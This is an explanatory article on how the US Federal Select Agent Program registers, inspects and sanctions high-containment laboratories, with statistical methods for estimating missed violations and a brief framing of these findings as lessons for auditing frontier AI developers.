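# What biosafety inspection records reveal about auditing frontier AI developers

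## How high-containment laboratories are inspected, and what an audit of an AI developer is

A high-containment laboratory handles pathogens that cause serious or fatal disease, such as the Ebola virus or the bacterium behind tuberculosis. In the United States, an organisation that wants to hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must first register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture have run jointly since 2003. Registered organisations undergo inspections and staff background checks, and must report accidents. Researchers now propose that outsiders conduct somewhat similar examinations of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Those examinations are new, whereas laboratory inspection has more than twenty years of records, including records of what inspectors overlooked.

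### Biosafety levels and select agents

Microbiologists sort laboratories into four biosafety levels, each of which adds precautions to the level below it. "High-containment" means levels 3 and 4. A CDC training lesson gives example microbes for each level. Level 1 is for microbes that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults, such as a harmless strain of *E. coli*, and people handle them on an ordinary bench. Level 2 is for microbes that pose a moderate hazard, such as *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin infections. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, such as *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*. Level 4 is for exotic agents that often kill the people they infect, such as the Ebola and Marburg viruses. Workers at that level may wear a sealed suit with its own air supply, pressurized so that air flows out through any tear.

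A biosafety level describes a room and the way people work in it. A select agent is an organism or toxin on a federal list of those that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The list includes the smallpox virus, the plague bacterium, ricin, foot-and-mouth disease virus and a bacterium that wilts crops. The program puts the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse in a class called Tier 1, which has extra security rules.

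The two classifications do not match, so the program does not inspect every laboratory that works at level 3. *M. tuberculosis*, for example, is not a select agent, so a laboratory can work on it at level 3 for years without an inspection by the program. The program also covers some work at level 2, for which 65 registered entities (the program's term for the organisations it registers) had approval in 2024. The list also changes. Three species of *Brucella*, a bacterium that people can catch from livestock, were among the agents that CDC-registered entities most often held in 2024, but they are not on the current list.

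According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report, 230 entities were registered at the end of 2024, down from 291 in 2015, and 8,902 people were approved to handle select agents. Universities and colleges made up 36% of the entities, and state and local government bodies made up 29%; the rest were companies, federal agencies and non-profits. Most had level 3 laboratories. Only eight had level 4 laboratories, and five of those eight belong to the federal government, so at the highest level the program mostly inspects other federal agencies.

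### From application to certificate

Suppose a university wants to study *Yersinia pestis*, the plague bacterium, in a level 3 laboratory. Under the federal rules in *Select Agents and Toxins* (eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations), the university needs a certificate of registration to possess the organism. Plague is a human disease, so the application goes to the CDC. An application for a pathogen that threatens only livestock or crops would go to the Department of Agriculture. The university describes its facility, the agents it wants, the people who will have access, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. It also names a Responsible Official, who must have the authority to make colleagues comply and be physically present at the university.

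Everyone with access needs an FBI security check. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Haines and Gronvall, 2023) describes the steps. The Responsible Official requests access through the program's online system and generates an identifying number for the person, who fills in a form and two fingerprint cards. The packet then goes to the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group, whose staff search electronic records for anything that bars the person by statute, such as a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use or unlawful presence in the country. In 2024 they found 18 such people, while the program granted 4,210 approvals. An approval lasts at most three years.

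A records check reveals little about whether someone with a clean record has bad intentions. For Tier 1 agents, such as plague, the university must therefore run its own suitability scheme. It screens people before giving them access, continues to observe them afterwards, and expects staff to report concerns about themselves and one another.

Program inspectors then visit and compare the premises and documents with the application. If everything meets the rules, the program issues the certificate. This can take years. The program had 15 new applications under review during 2024, 12 of them submitted in earlier years, and one of the seven it approved had arrived in 2019. The certificate covers one location, specific agents and specific activities, so the university needs further approval to add a room, an agent or an activity. The program approved 960 such amendments in 2024. The certificate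 lasts at most three years, and then the university has to renew it.

### Six kinds of inspection

The program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. It sorts them by purpose (some visits had more than one, and these counts go by the main one):

- A new entity inspection covers all of an applicant's laboratories and documents before the program grants or refuses a registration (5 in 2024).
- A renewal inspection, typically every three years, is a comprehensive review of everything under the registration (24).
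- An amendment assessment checks a change that needs a visit before approval, such as extra laboratory space (15).
- A maximum containment inspection deals with level 4 laboratories and the documents specific to them (9).
- A verification inspection covers selected parts of a registration, those with the highest risk of compliance problems, and often checks whether the entity has fixed what inspectors found last time (141).
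- A compliance inspection reviews an entity's registration, laboratories and documents with a focus on compliance issues (2).

So about seven in ten visits were verification inspections. Choosing the riskiest parts is a sensible use of inspectors' time, but it means they deliberately leave some of the entity unexamined on a usual visit.

Inspectors may arrive without notice. The university must let them enter any site where regulated work is done and copy any record of that work. The program also makes announced visits, which it schedules through an online system that shows entities in advance which items inspectors will assess. A laboratory that fixes problems before a visit becomes safer, but inspectors then see it in better condition than usual. The university must also inspect itself. Once a year, the Responsible Official must make sure that someone checks every registered space, records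 the results and corrects any deficiencies.

### Departures and the enforcement ladder

After a visit, program staff review the inspectors' observations and documents to identify departures, which are the entity's failures to meet a regulation. They rate each departure's severity, consult the program's leadership and lawyers where a rule needs interpreting, and send the report to the entity. The Federal Select Agent Program aims to do this within 30 business days. In 2025 it took an average of 19 business days across 164 reports, and 19 of the 20 late reports followed that autumn's lapse in government funding. If a violation poses an immediate threat, the program aims to issue a formal demand to act within ten business days.

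The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, a guide on the program's website in 2020, gives examples of low, moderate and serious departures. Low departures include inadequate laboratory signs and copying errors in an inventory. Moderate ones include centrifuges without adequate safety cups and skipping the yearly self-inspection. Serious ones include keeping select agents in an unregistered room, giving access to a person without FBI clearance, and refusing to let inspectors in. Many of the examples concern paperwork, such as a plan that lacks names or an annual review that nobody did. An inspector can establish these from a file, but it is harder to establish how people handle vials day to day.

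The entity must correct every departure, whatever its severity, and document the correction. If it has a history of repeated departures, the program may monitor its corrections closely and make extra visits. When the departures suggest a systemic failure, the entity can either resolve them all within 30 days or enter a corrective action plan with a timetable and regular progress reports. The plan is officially voluntary, but an entity that declines it and misses the 30-day deadline risks losing its registration.

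Orders to stop work are more severe. An immediate action order can halt one activity, one scientist's work or the use of one room. Suspension stops all work with select agents across the entity, which may keep its stocks only in secure storage. Revocation ends the registration, and the program reserves it for entities that are unwilling or unable to comply. An entity can appeal a revocation, which stays in force during the appeal. Suspensions and revocations are rare, and the program issued none in 2024.

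Fines follow a separate process. The program refers cases for possible civil penalties to the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent department, or to the enforcement staff of the Department of Agriculture's inspection service. Suspected crimes go to the FBI.

### What laboratories must report

Inspectors are away for most of the year, so the program relies on reports from laboratory staff between visits. An entity must notify the program immediately when it discovers a theft, loss or release. A loss is a failure to account for material, even if the material is later found. A release is a worker's exposure to a select agent, or the agent's escape beyond the primary containment barrier, such as the ventilated cabinet where staff handle it. The entity gives the first notice by telephone, fax or email, stating the agent, the place, the estimated quantity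 and, for a release, the number of people it may have exposed. It must then submit a full form within seven days. Clinical and diagnostic laboratories outside the program have the same duty if they find a select agent in a specimen.

The definition of a release is broad. Haines and Gronvall describe someone dropping and breaking a vial in a level 3 room where everybody is wearing the right protective equipment. The entity files a report even though the agent reaches nobody. A release report therefore doesn't imply an infection, and most releases never leave the building. The duty to report starts only at discovery, so exposures that nobody notices go unreported.

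Staff and outsiders can also report biosafety and security concerns without going through the laboratory's management. The inspectors general of the two departments run confidential lines that any member of the public may use, and the Responsible Official must give staff the contact details so that they can report anonymously. Since 2015 the lines have received no more than five reports a year, and in 2024 they received one, in a field with almost 9,000 approved people. The low numbers could mean that there is little to report, or that people with concerns keep quiet or take them elsewhere.

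### Frontier AI developers and audits

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "near" as no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. It includes companies that substantially extend an existing model, but not those that only build products on someone else's. Like a pathogen in a freezer, a model is a hazard from the day the company has it, even if the public has not seen it. An intruder may steal the model or tamper with it. The company may use a model internally that it considers too dangerous to sell, and the model may do damage there by pursuing the wrong goal or by being unreliable. Managers who want to meet a launch date may press the safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early.

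In a frontier AI audit, outsiders with access to non-public information examine whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and its practices adequate. They verify claims such as how much computing power the company used in training, and they compare its practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and the best practice in the industry. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to examine the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power and records of how the company made its decisions. They think testing a finished model would not be enough, because risk also comes from the hardware, the surrounding software and the way the company governs itself. They have private auditors in mind, so a bad audit would not by itself stop any work. By contrast, the government inspects high-containment laboratories, and its Select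 Agent Program can revoke a laboratory's registration.

An AI auditor would be in much the same position as a laboratory inspector, with limited time on site and a heavy reliance on what the organisation chooses to disclose. High-containment laboratories have worked under this arrangement for two decades, long enough for their records to be used to study what visits and self-reports catch.

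## What a count of violations can say about violations nobody found

Alongside its 164 inspection reports in 2025, the Federal Select Agent Program issued two formal demands for urgent action. So roughly 1.2% of inspections turned up something urgent. (The ratio is approximate, because seven of the reports dealt with visits in 2024, and reports on 12 visits in December 2025 were still pending.) Perhaps the laboratories were in good order, or perhaps the inspectors missed a lot. The 1.2% is compatible with both, because it is the product of two unknowns:

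*share of inspections with a finding = share of sites with a violation × detection rate*

The detection rate is the share of a site's violations that an inspection finds. The formula assumes that the visited sites are typical, that none has more than one urgent violation, and that inspectors never report a violation that isn't there. If inspectors catch every urgent violation, 1.2% of sites had one. If they catch one in ten, 12% did, and if they catch one in fifty, 61% did. The count rules out only detection rates below 1.2%, because they would require more sites with urgent violations than there are sites.

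Experimenters who already know where the faults are can directly measure what share of them inspectors find. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See (2015) described an experiment in which 82 inspectors checked 140 nuclear weapons parts for eight kinds of defect. They correctly rejected 85% of the defective parts. But they had every part in front of them, while someone inspecting a whole site sees only some of it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, recounts that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inspects US nuclear plants, once asked its senior managers what share of a plant's activities its inspectors witness or otherwise evaluate each year, and the answer was 5%. An inspector who recognises 85% of the faults in view but views only 5% of the activity would catch about 4% of all faults, if they were spread evenly. NRC inspectors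 concentrate on the equipment that matters most, such as emergency diesel generators, so they probably catch a larger share of serious faults, but we can't tell from their findings how much larger.

### Reported incidents

The same problem affects the accident reports that laboratories file themselves:

*reported incidents = true incidents × reporting rate*

The reporting rate is the share of incidents that the people involved report to the authority. Suppose a laboratory has 40 incidents in a year and its staff report half of them, or 20. The next year it has 30 incidents, but a new manager has persuaded staff to speak up and they report 80%, or 24. Reports have risen by a fifth while incidents have fallen by a quarter, so anyone who judged the laboratory by its reports would conclude that it had become more dangerous.

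Something like this seems to have happened at French nuclear plants, whose managers must report significant safety events to the national safety authority. French law also requires a local commission to monitor each plant and inform nearby residents, and the commissions' budgets range from about €5,000 to more than €190,000 a year. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, asked whether better-funded commissions made plants safer or only made managers more forthcoming. They couldn't answer this from the number of reports, so they also looked at plant reliability and at automatic reactor shutdowns, which managers can't hide because the plant's electricity output changes. Because plants that cause more concern might also attract larger commission budgets, the researchers used errors in local governments' revenue forecasts, which alter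 the budgets for reasons unrelated to the plants. They estimated that an extra €2,000 a year raised managers' compliance with the reporting rules by about 1%, but found no significant increase in the care managers took over safety.

### Estimating the total from two lists

If two separate sources list incidents at the same place, the overlap between them gives an estimate of how many incidents both missed. The method is called capture-recapture. As *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains, it comes from ecology, where researchers catch and tag some animals, release them, and later check how many of a second catch carry tags. Epidemiologists replace the two catches with two lists of patients, and a patient on both lists counts as a tagged animal. With *n₁* cases on the first list, *n₂* on the second and *m* on both, the estimated total is

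*N = n₁ × n₂ / m*

Suppose inspectors list 20 incidents at a laboratory in a year, a staff survey turns up 30, and 6 are on both lists. The survey caught 6 of the inspectors' 20, or 30%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, then its 30 are 30% of the total, and about 100 incidents occurred. The two lists contain 44 different incidents, so about 56 are on neither. The inspectors found 20 of the 100, a detection rate of about 20%. Health researchers use the same division to judge disease reporting. *The Czech Surveillance System for Invasive Pneumococcal Disease, 2008-2013* divides reported cases by the estimated true number to get the share that the system caught.

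The estimate is very rough because the overlap is only six. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a version of the formula adjusted for small samples, (*n₁* + 1)(*n₂* + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which gives 92 for the invented laboratory. The usual 95% interval runs from about 46 to 138, and its lower end is barely above the 44 incidents that somebody recorded.

The Dutch study also gives the method's assumptions. Both lists must cover the same population, which here means the same rooms, the same year and the same definition of an incident. Someone must be able to match entries between the lists reliably, which is hard if the staff survey is anonymous and short on detail. An incident's appearance on one list must not affect whether it appears on the other. And every incident must have the same chance of appearing on a given list.

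Laboratory incidents are unlikely to meet the last condition. A burst tube that empties the room is hard to miss, but a small tear in a glove may escape the person wearing it. If inspectors and staff notice only conspicuous incidents, the same figures of 20, 30 and 6 imply about 100 conspicuous incidents, and there could be another 50 or 500 quiet ones that neither list could have caught. Medical lists have the same problem. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) gives the example of cancer registries that compare death certificates with hospital discharge records, both of which tend to include the more severe cases. According to *On the estimation of population size* (2017), this kind of positive dependence often makes the two-list formula fail in public health and leads to estimates that are too low.

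Lists can also overlap because people talk to each other, which makes the estimate too low. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a paper on workplace deaths in Norway, points out that when the police and the labour inspectorate know of a death, the doctor who writes the death certificate has probably heard that it was work-related. But if staff who have already told an inspector about an incident don't repeat it in a survey, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high.

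A third list helps, because testing whether any number of lists depend on one another takes at least one more list. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three for this reason, but the review found only one study that had used them. Extra lists don't solve the problem if they all favour the same cases. Where resources allow, a better remedy is to make the second list a random sample, as *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) proposes for disease. In a laboratory, that could mean choosing rooms and weeks at random and examining them thoroughly, regardless of what had been reported about them. The examination would still have to be good enough to find incidents that are easy to miss.

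A comparison from the nuclear industry shows how hard it can be to interpret two lists of inspection findings. The Los Angeles Times, in *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* (1993), reported that an anti-nuclear group had compared confidential reports by the industry's own inspectors with the NRC's public ones. The NRC's reports noted fewer than half of the shortcomings that the industry's inspectors had identified. Under a capture-recapture reading, the NRC's detection rate was below 50%. But the NRC's inspectors had access to the industry's findings, which should have increased the overlap, so their unaided rate may have been even lower. Or they may have known about the other shortcomings and thought them too minor to publish, in which case the comparison measures what the NRC chose to report.

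### What a clean record proves

Suppose all 164 inspections had found nothing urgent. That wouldn't show that no site had an urgent violation, but it would limit how common such violations could be. If a share *p* of sites are in violation and inspectors are perfect, the chance that *n* independent inspections all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

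*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

If 164 inspections all find no violations, the upper bound on the true violation rate is about 1.8%. At any higher rate, 164 clean inspections in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. The Select Agent Program inspected five new applicants in 2024. For five clean inspections the bound is about 45%, so even if the inspectors missed nothing, almost half of all such sites could have violations.

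Inspectors miss some violations, so the bound applies to the violation rate multiplied by the detection rate. If they catch one violation in ten, 164 clean inspections only show that fewer than about 18% of sites are in violation. With five clean inspections and a detection rate below 45%, the bound exceeds 100%, so the record can't rule out any violation rate.

Independence between visits is also a strong assumption. Five visits by the same team with the same checklist will tend to miss the same things, so they may provide little more evidence than one. Even a site that follows every rule can be dangerous if the rules omit a hazard. An NRC-commissioned research report on nuclear plants warned against equating an absence of violations with safety.

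### Estimating violations and detection together

The economist Jonathan Feinstein tried to use inspection records to separate how often violations occur from how likely inspectors are to detect them. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, analysed more than 1,000 NRC inspections of 17 plants. He assumed that the number of violations between inspections follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of infrequent events, with an average that depends on the plant's age, its reactor type, its main owner's bond rating and past NRC sanctions. In his model, the chance of detecting a violation can differ from one inspector to the next, and a violation that one inspector misses may still be there for the next.

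Under this approach a clean inspection no longer counts as a clean plant. In the simplest case its probability is

*P(clean report) = P(no violation) + P(violation) × P(inspector misses it)*

and the analyst looks for the violation and detection rates that make the whole set of actual reports most probable.

This can work because different inspectors visit similar plants. Suppose one inspector records a violation on 30% of visits and a colleague does so on 15% of visits to comparable plants. The colleague probably detects about half as much. That comparison is fairly secure, but the absolute level is much less so, because the first inspector might be catching everything, with 30% of plants in violation, or only half, with 60% in violation. Feinstein acknowledged the problem in a later study of tax audits, *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991). He showed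 that in one version of the model the data depend only on the average violation rate times the average detection rate, as in the first formula. In other versions the analyst can separate the two, but only by assuming particular statistical distributions. Bizet and colleagues criticise the nuclear study for such assumptions, which they call "rather arbitrary" because economic theory doesn't support them.

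With that caution, the nuclear study found that inspectors differed substantially. It also found that the type of reactor affected violations, but the owner's finances and past sanctions did not. *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990) found large differences among workplace-safety inspectors too. A site's violation count therefore depends partly on who inspected it, and a ranking of sites by count is unreliable unless it accounts for differences among inspectors.

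The tax study covered more than 5,000 returns from 1982 and 1985 and estimated that the average examiner detected about half of the evasion, though examiners varied widely. The resulting estimate of total unpaid tax for 1987 was $83.7 billion. The tax authority had estimated $84.9 billion by a different method, which relied largely on second examiners rechecking returns with extra information. The agreement is some reason to trust the study's method. But the model implied that examiners were worse at spotting false deductions than hidden income, although deductions leave a paper trail. Feinstein found this troubling and warned readers to be careful with absolute rates. He suggested giving outstanding examiners a set of reference cases and using their results to calibrate everyone else's.

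Macher, Mayo and Nickerson later found a similar spread in *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, a study of over 14,000 US Food and Drug Administration inspections of drug factories. After they allowed for differences between factories, some investigators were 30% more likely than the median investigator to impose a sanction, and others were 20% less likely. Training and experience explained part of the variation. Some of the rest could come from differences in strictness, because two investigators may see the same fault and disagree about whether it deserves a sanction.

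### Violations that inspections prevent

All these calculations start from the violations present when the inspector arrives, but the prospect of a visit may change that number. In a hypothetical group of 100 laboratories, 20 would break a rule if nobody ever inspected them, but 15 of those comply because they expect inspections. Inspectors then visit all 100 and catch two of the five remaining violations. The program has prevented or caught 17 violations, but its records contain only the two that inspectors caught.

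To count the other 15, a researcher has to compare places or periods with different amounts of enforcement. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied the enforcement of pollution rules and found that one more fine produced substantially more compliance than one more inspection. Expecting an inspection can also lead companies to hide violations instead of fixing them. Heyes (1994) cites extensive anecdotal evidence that US firms had found ways to make their activities harder for environmental inspectors to examine. If inspectors find fewer violations after inspections become more frequent, the cause could be better compliance or better concealment.

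## What inspectors' records show

In 2024, the Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections and issued no suspensions or revocations. Two entities were on corrective action plans, one dating from 2020 and the other from 2024, and only one plan was still running at the end of December. The program referred one entity for possible fines over its inventory and records. Since 2015, the yearly number of such referrals has ranged from zero to seven. The program also told the FBI about 14 security matters. Nine were losses, and eight of those were record-keeping errors, such as a laboratory using up material without updating its inventory. Another of the 14 matters was a suspected phishing email.

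The Federal Select Agent Program concludes that most entities comply, "as evidenced by the small number of compliance issues". But its annual report counts only referrals and formal measures such as corrective action plans and suspensions. It omits the number of departures from the rules that inspectors found, so an entity could have twenty, correct them all and not appear in those figures.

For 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program has published little beyond its count of 164 inspection reports and two urgent "immediate action" findings, one from each of the two agencies that run it. As of July 2026, CDC's list of publications, *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*, had no annual report for 2025. The previous six annual reports all came out between September and November of the following year. The late inspection reports that followed the funding lapse were unusual, because every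 report had been on time in each of the three previous years.

### How the program grades a departure

Since 2019 the program has graded every departure from its rules as low, moderate or serious. A low departure is unlikely to pose an immediate threat to health or security. A moderate one could become a threat if nobody corrects it. A serious one is an immediate threat or shows that the entity needs to change how it runs its whole operation.

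On the Federal Select Agent Program's published scale, for example, copying errors in an inventory are a low departure. The departure is moderate if the record lacks several required items, such as the strain and the date the laboratory acquired it, and serious if the inventory is so inaccurate that nobody could tell whether a vial had gone missing.

Serious departures that call for immediate action include exhaust filters that have failed certification and a level 3 laboratory without the inward airflow that keeps contaminated air in the room.

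A departure graded low can still matter for safety. Failing to hold the yearly emergency drill is graded low, but without a drill nobody knows whether staff could cope with a real emergency.

### Departures from 2019 to 2023

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures*, a slide presentation, counts 3,446 departures over these five years. Of those, 2,582 (75%) were low severity, 700 (20%) were moderate and 164 (5%) were serious. Biosafety accounted for 44%, and security, records, training and incident response for 10% to 13% each. Inspectors also noted 1,267 "general concerns", which are not yet departures and don't require a response from the entity.

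| Year | Inspections | Share unannounced | Departures per inspection | Serious departures | Immediate action findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 189 | 48% | 4.4 | 56 | 9 |
| 2020 | 149 | 11% | 3.4 | 34 | 11 |
| 2021 | 206 | 0% | 3.3 | 34 | 6 |
| 2022 | 198 | 2% | 3.3 | 12 | 2 |
| 2023 | 198 | 41% | 3.9 | 28 | 6 |

The fourth column divides each year's departures by its inspections. The results differ slightly from the program's own averages, but the difference for 2023 affects the trend. That year had 771 departures in 198 inspections, or 3.9 per inspection, an increase on 2022. The program gives 3.1 for 2023 and describes a gentle decline from 4.2 in 2019. Serious departures fell from 6.7% of findings to 3.6% over the whole period, though they more than doubled between 2022 and 2023.

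The pandemic also changed how inspectors worked. In 2020 they did most inspections remotely, by reviewing documents and interviewing staff. On-site visits resumed in 2021, but inspectors still did part of the work remotely. An earlier version of the slides, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures* (2023), warned that changes in the frequency of departures "may reflect sampling and not real trends".

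Inspectors carried out the same number of inspections in 2022 and 2023. Nearly every entity had advance notice in 2022, but about four in ten had none in 2023. Departures rose by 17%, even though fewer of the 2023 visits were comprehensive renewal inspections, as one would expect if laboratories tidy up before announced visits. But in 2021 inspectors announced every visit and still found 34 serious departures, so advance notice can't be the whole explanation.

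Only 119 of the 3,446 departures were repeats of earlier ones, and most of the repeats were in training and biosafety. This suggests that entities usually fix what inspectors point out, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because many visits cover only part of a registration, and a fault can recur in a part that the next inspectors skip.

### What inspectors found from 2013 to 2015

HHS OIG's *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017), a review by the health department's inspector general, covers the 500 inspections that the CDC made under the program over three years. Inspectors recorded 8,111 observations, or instances of potential non-compliance, at 275 entities. Every entity had at least two, the median was 22 and the highest total was 161.

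Biosafety accounted for 31% of the observations and security for 29%. Nearly three-quarters of the biosafety observations were departures from two federal guides to laboratory practice. The most common security observation, with 268 instances, concerned procedures for reporting suspected crimes to the Responsible Official and other authorities.

These figures work out to 16 observations per inspection, compared with fewer than four departures per inspection from 2019 to 2023. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the later one includes the Department of Agriculture's inspections and leaves out lesser worries, which are counted separately as general concerns. Adding those concerns raises the later average only to about five, so most of the gap remains. Laboratories may have improved, or inspectors may have started grouping several faults under one departure or looking less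 hard.

The three-grade scale was not yet in force in those years. In summer 2015 the CDC's director ordered a 90-day internal review of the agency's side of the program, and the CDC published the review as *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*. According to HHS OIG, the reviewers recommended basing enforcement priorities on the risk of the violation, and by February 2016 the two agencies were drafting a scale.

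*Characterization of Departures from Regulatory Requirements Identified During Inspections* (Bjork and Sosin, 2017) assigns a risk level and a score to each observation from 296 CDC-led inspections in 2014 and 2015. It includes only biosafety (1,153) and security (1,114) observations. Equipment and facilities made up the largest group of biosafety observations (28%), and restrictions on access made up the largest group of security observations (33%). The most frequent higher-risk observations were containment problems and inventory discrepancies.

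They also added up the scores for each inspection and compared the totals by type of entity. The median was 17 for companies, 13 for private non-profits, 10 for universities, 10 for federal agencies and 8 for state and local government. Because the total includes everything inspectors found, a large site with many rooms will tend to score worse than an equally careful small one. So the higher median for companies doesn't prove that they are more careless.

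The median biosafety score was 13 at level 4 laboratories and 5 elsewhere, while the median security score was 0 at level 4 laboratories and 4 elsewhere. Level 4 laboratories have more safety equipment that can fail an inspection. Their low security score could mean that security is good, or that inspectors on these visits concentrate on containment. Entities that held select agents also did worse than registered entities that held none. In the first group, 10% of security observations were in the upper risk levels, compared with none in the second group, which had no vials to miscount.

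Sosin had inside knowledge of the program; a proposed rule from the CDC (2016) lists him as acting director of the agency's select agent division. The study's peer-review plan, CDC's *Characterization of regulatory departures identified during inspections*, provided for ten clearance reviewers, two journal reviewers and one reviewer from the Department of Agriculture, who directed the partner program there. The study is therefore largely a regulator's account of its own work, although it did recommend changes, including more unannounced inspections.

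### Announced and unannounced visits

In the period that HHS OIG reviewed, the CDC wanted about 30% of its inspections to be unannounced. The actual share was 9% in 2013, 9% in 2014 and 40% in 2015. Officials said they announced more visits in the first two years to teach staff about newly revised rules, since more staff attend when they know the inspectors are coming. Across the whole program, 62% of inspections were unannounced in the first seven months of 2024.

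The inspector general's figures do not clearly show whether unannounced inspections produce more observations than announced ones. The median was 13 observations for announced inspections and 10 for unannounced ones, but two-thirds of the unannounced visits were verification inspections, whereas most of the announced ones were full renewals. Among renewals alone, the median was 22 without notice and 13 with it, though only 11 renewals were unannounced. Among verification inspections the difference went the other way, with 9 observations without notice and 14 with it.

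The evidence on severity is more consistent. Bjork and Sosin found that 21% of biosafety observations from unannounced inspections were in the upper risk levels, compared with 12% from announced ones. For security observations, the figures were 18% and 7%. Laboratories that get a warning may fix their worst problems before inspectors arrive, or inspectors may save surprise visits for laboratories they already distrust. The CDC had no formal policy for deciding which visits to announce, and 20 of its 25 compliance inspections, which follow an incident or a complaint, were unannounced. To separate the two explanations, the program would have to choose at random which laboratories get a warning.

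### What laboratories find when they inspect themselves

For *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018), HHS OIG asked 21 entities about their yearly self-inspections from 2013 to 2015 and surveyed 24 CDC inspectors. Eighteen said they had inspected every area every year. Of the other three entities, one had done no self-inspections because its Responsible Official did not understand the duty. Another had checked only the storage room in 2013 and left out two laboratories where people used the agents. The third skipped 2015 because of holiday scheduling conflicts.

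Entities found much less in their self-inspections than the program's inspectors did. The rules that a self-inspection should cover fall into ten areas, such as training, security and records. On average, entities found faults in about one area, while CDC inspectors found faults in five at the same entities. Some entities did their self-inspection after the CDC's visit, when they might already have fixed the problems. But 14 of the 20 that did self-inspections did theirs beforehand, typically about three months earlier, so they had a fair chance to find the faults first.

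Part of the reason is that entities left areas out of their self-inspections. Their paperwork covered five of the ten areas on average, and no entity's covered all ten. Fifteen of the 24 inspectors thought self-inspections were not always thorough enough, and some put this down to the limits of self-policing or said that entities saw them as an administrative burden. The program's guidance also did not clearly state which areas a self-inspection had to cover, and 11 of the 21 entities said that inspectors applied the requirement inconsistently. The CDC agreed to clarify the requirement and provide more training.

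The inspector general chose the 21 entities to include a range of sizes and types, so the results may not hold for all registered entities.

The CDC's inspectors found faults in every area where entities found them. The inspectors may still have missed faults, even though this complete overlap would imply that they missed none under the two-list method for estimating missed incidents. The comparison matches broad areas of the rules, not individual faults, so both sides could find a training problem without finding the same one. The two lists also aren't independent, because inspectors read an entity's self-inspection records during a renewal visit.

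### Suspensions and revocations since 2003

Tracking the most severe sanctions over time requires combining sources that count them differently. The Verge Today's *CDC labs repeatedly violated bioterror pathogen safety guidelines* relays the count covering the longest period, from USA Today, which found that five laboratories had lost their licences since 2003. As relayed there, the count does not clearly distinguish suspension from revocation.

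| Period | Suspensions | Revocations | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2003 to May 2016 | 5 in all, of either kind | included in the 5 | The Verge Today |
| 2013 | 1 | 0 | HHS OIG, CDC side only |
| 2014 | 0 | 0 | HHS OIG, CDC side only |
| 2015 | 3 | 0 | HHS OIG, CDC side only |
| 2019 to 2022 | no figure | at least 1 | Federal Select Agent Program |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | Federal Select Agent Program |

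The newspaper's total of five suspensions is probably too low. It includes a CDC laboratory suspended in 2007, and the inspector general counted four suspensions from 2013 to 2015, so a total of five would mean there were no others in the program's first decade. The revocation in the fifth row comes from a passing mention in the program's slides of an entity that lost its registration before resolving all its departures.

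The four suspensions from 2013 to 2015 followed inadequate containment, unauthorised transfers or access, and widespread failures in training, records or security. All four entities later regained their registrations. In the same three years, the CDC made 50 referrals to other agencies. The 44 that went to the FBI or the Department of Agriculture all closed without criminal charges or other action.

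The table leaves out immediate action findings, which can lead to smaller stoppages. The program issued 34 of them from 2019 to 2023, so counting only suspensions understates how often it intervenes.

### Why there are many minor findings and few sanctions

Perhaps the system works, with inspectors catching lapses while they are small and entities correcting them before a penalty is needed. The low number of repeat departures fits this account. So does the fact that 12 of the 16 entities that entered corrective action plans from 2013 to 2015 had completed them by the end of 2016. The self-inspection study also shows that outside inspectors notice things a laboratory's own staff overlook.

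Inspectors may mostly find what is easy to check. The best evidence for this is the remote inspections of 2020. Inspectors that year recorded 3.4 departures per inspection, about the same as in the next two years, when they were visiting sites again. The proportion of serious departures, 6.6%, was almost the same as in 2019. If inspectors can find as many faults without entering the building, much of what they normally record is probably visible in documents and interviews. However, remote inspectors had more time for paperwork and may have found extra faults there in place of the physical ones they couldn't see. The largest number of departures in a single inspection also fell, from 22 in 2019 to 14, so remote inspection may have missed a good deal at the worst sites.

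Inspectors also find physical problems. Equipment and facilities were the largest category of biosafety observations in 2014 and 2015, and a failed exhaust filter is much more serious than a clerical error. Inspectors can check a filter or a training log when they arrive, but they may not see how people normally work. A scientist who usually skips a step when taking off contaminated gloves can do it properly for the two days of a visit.

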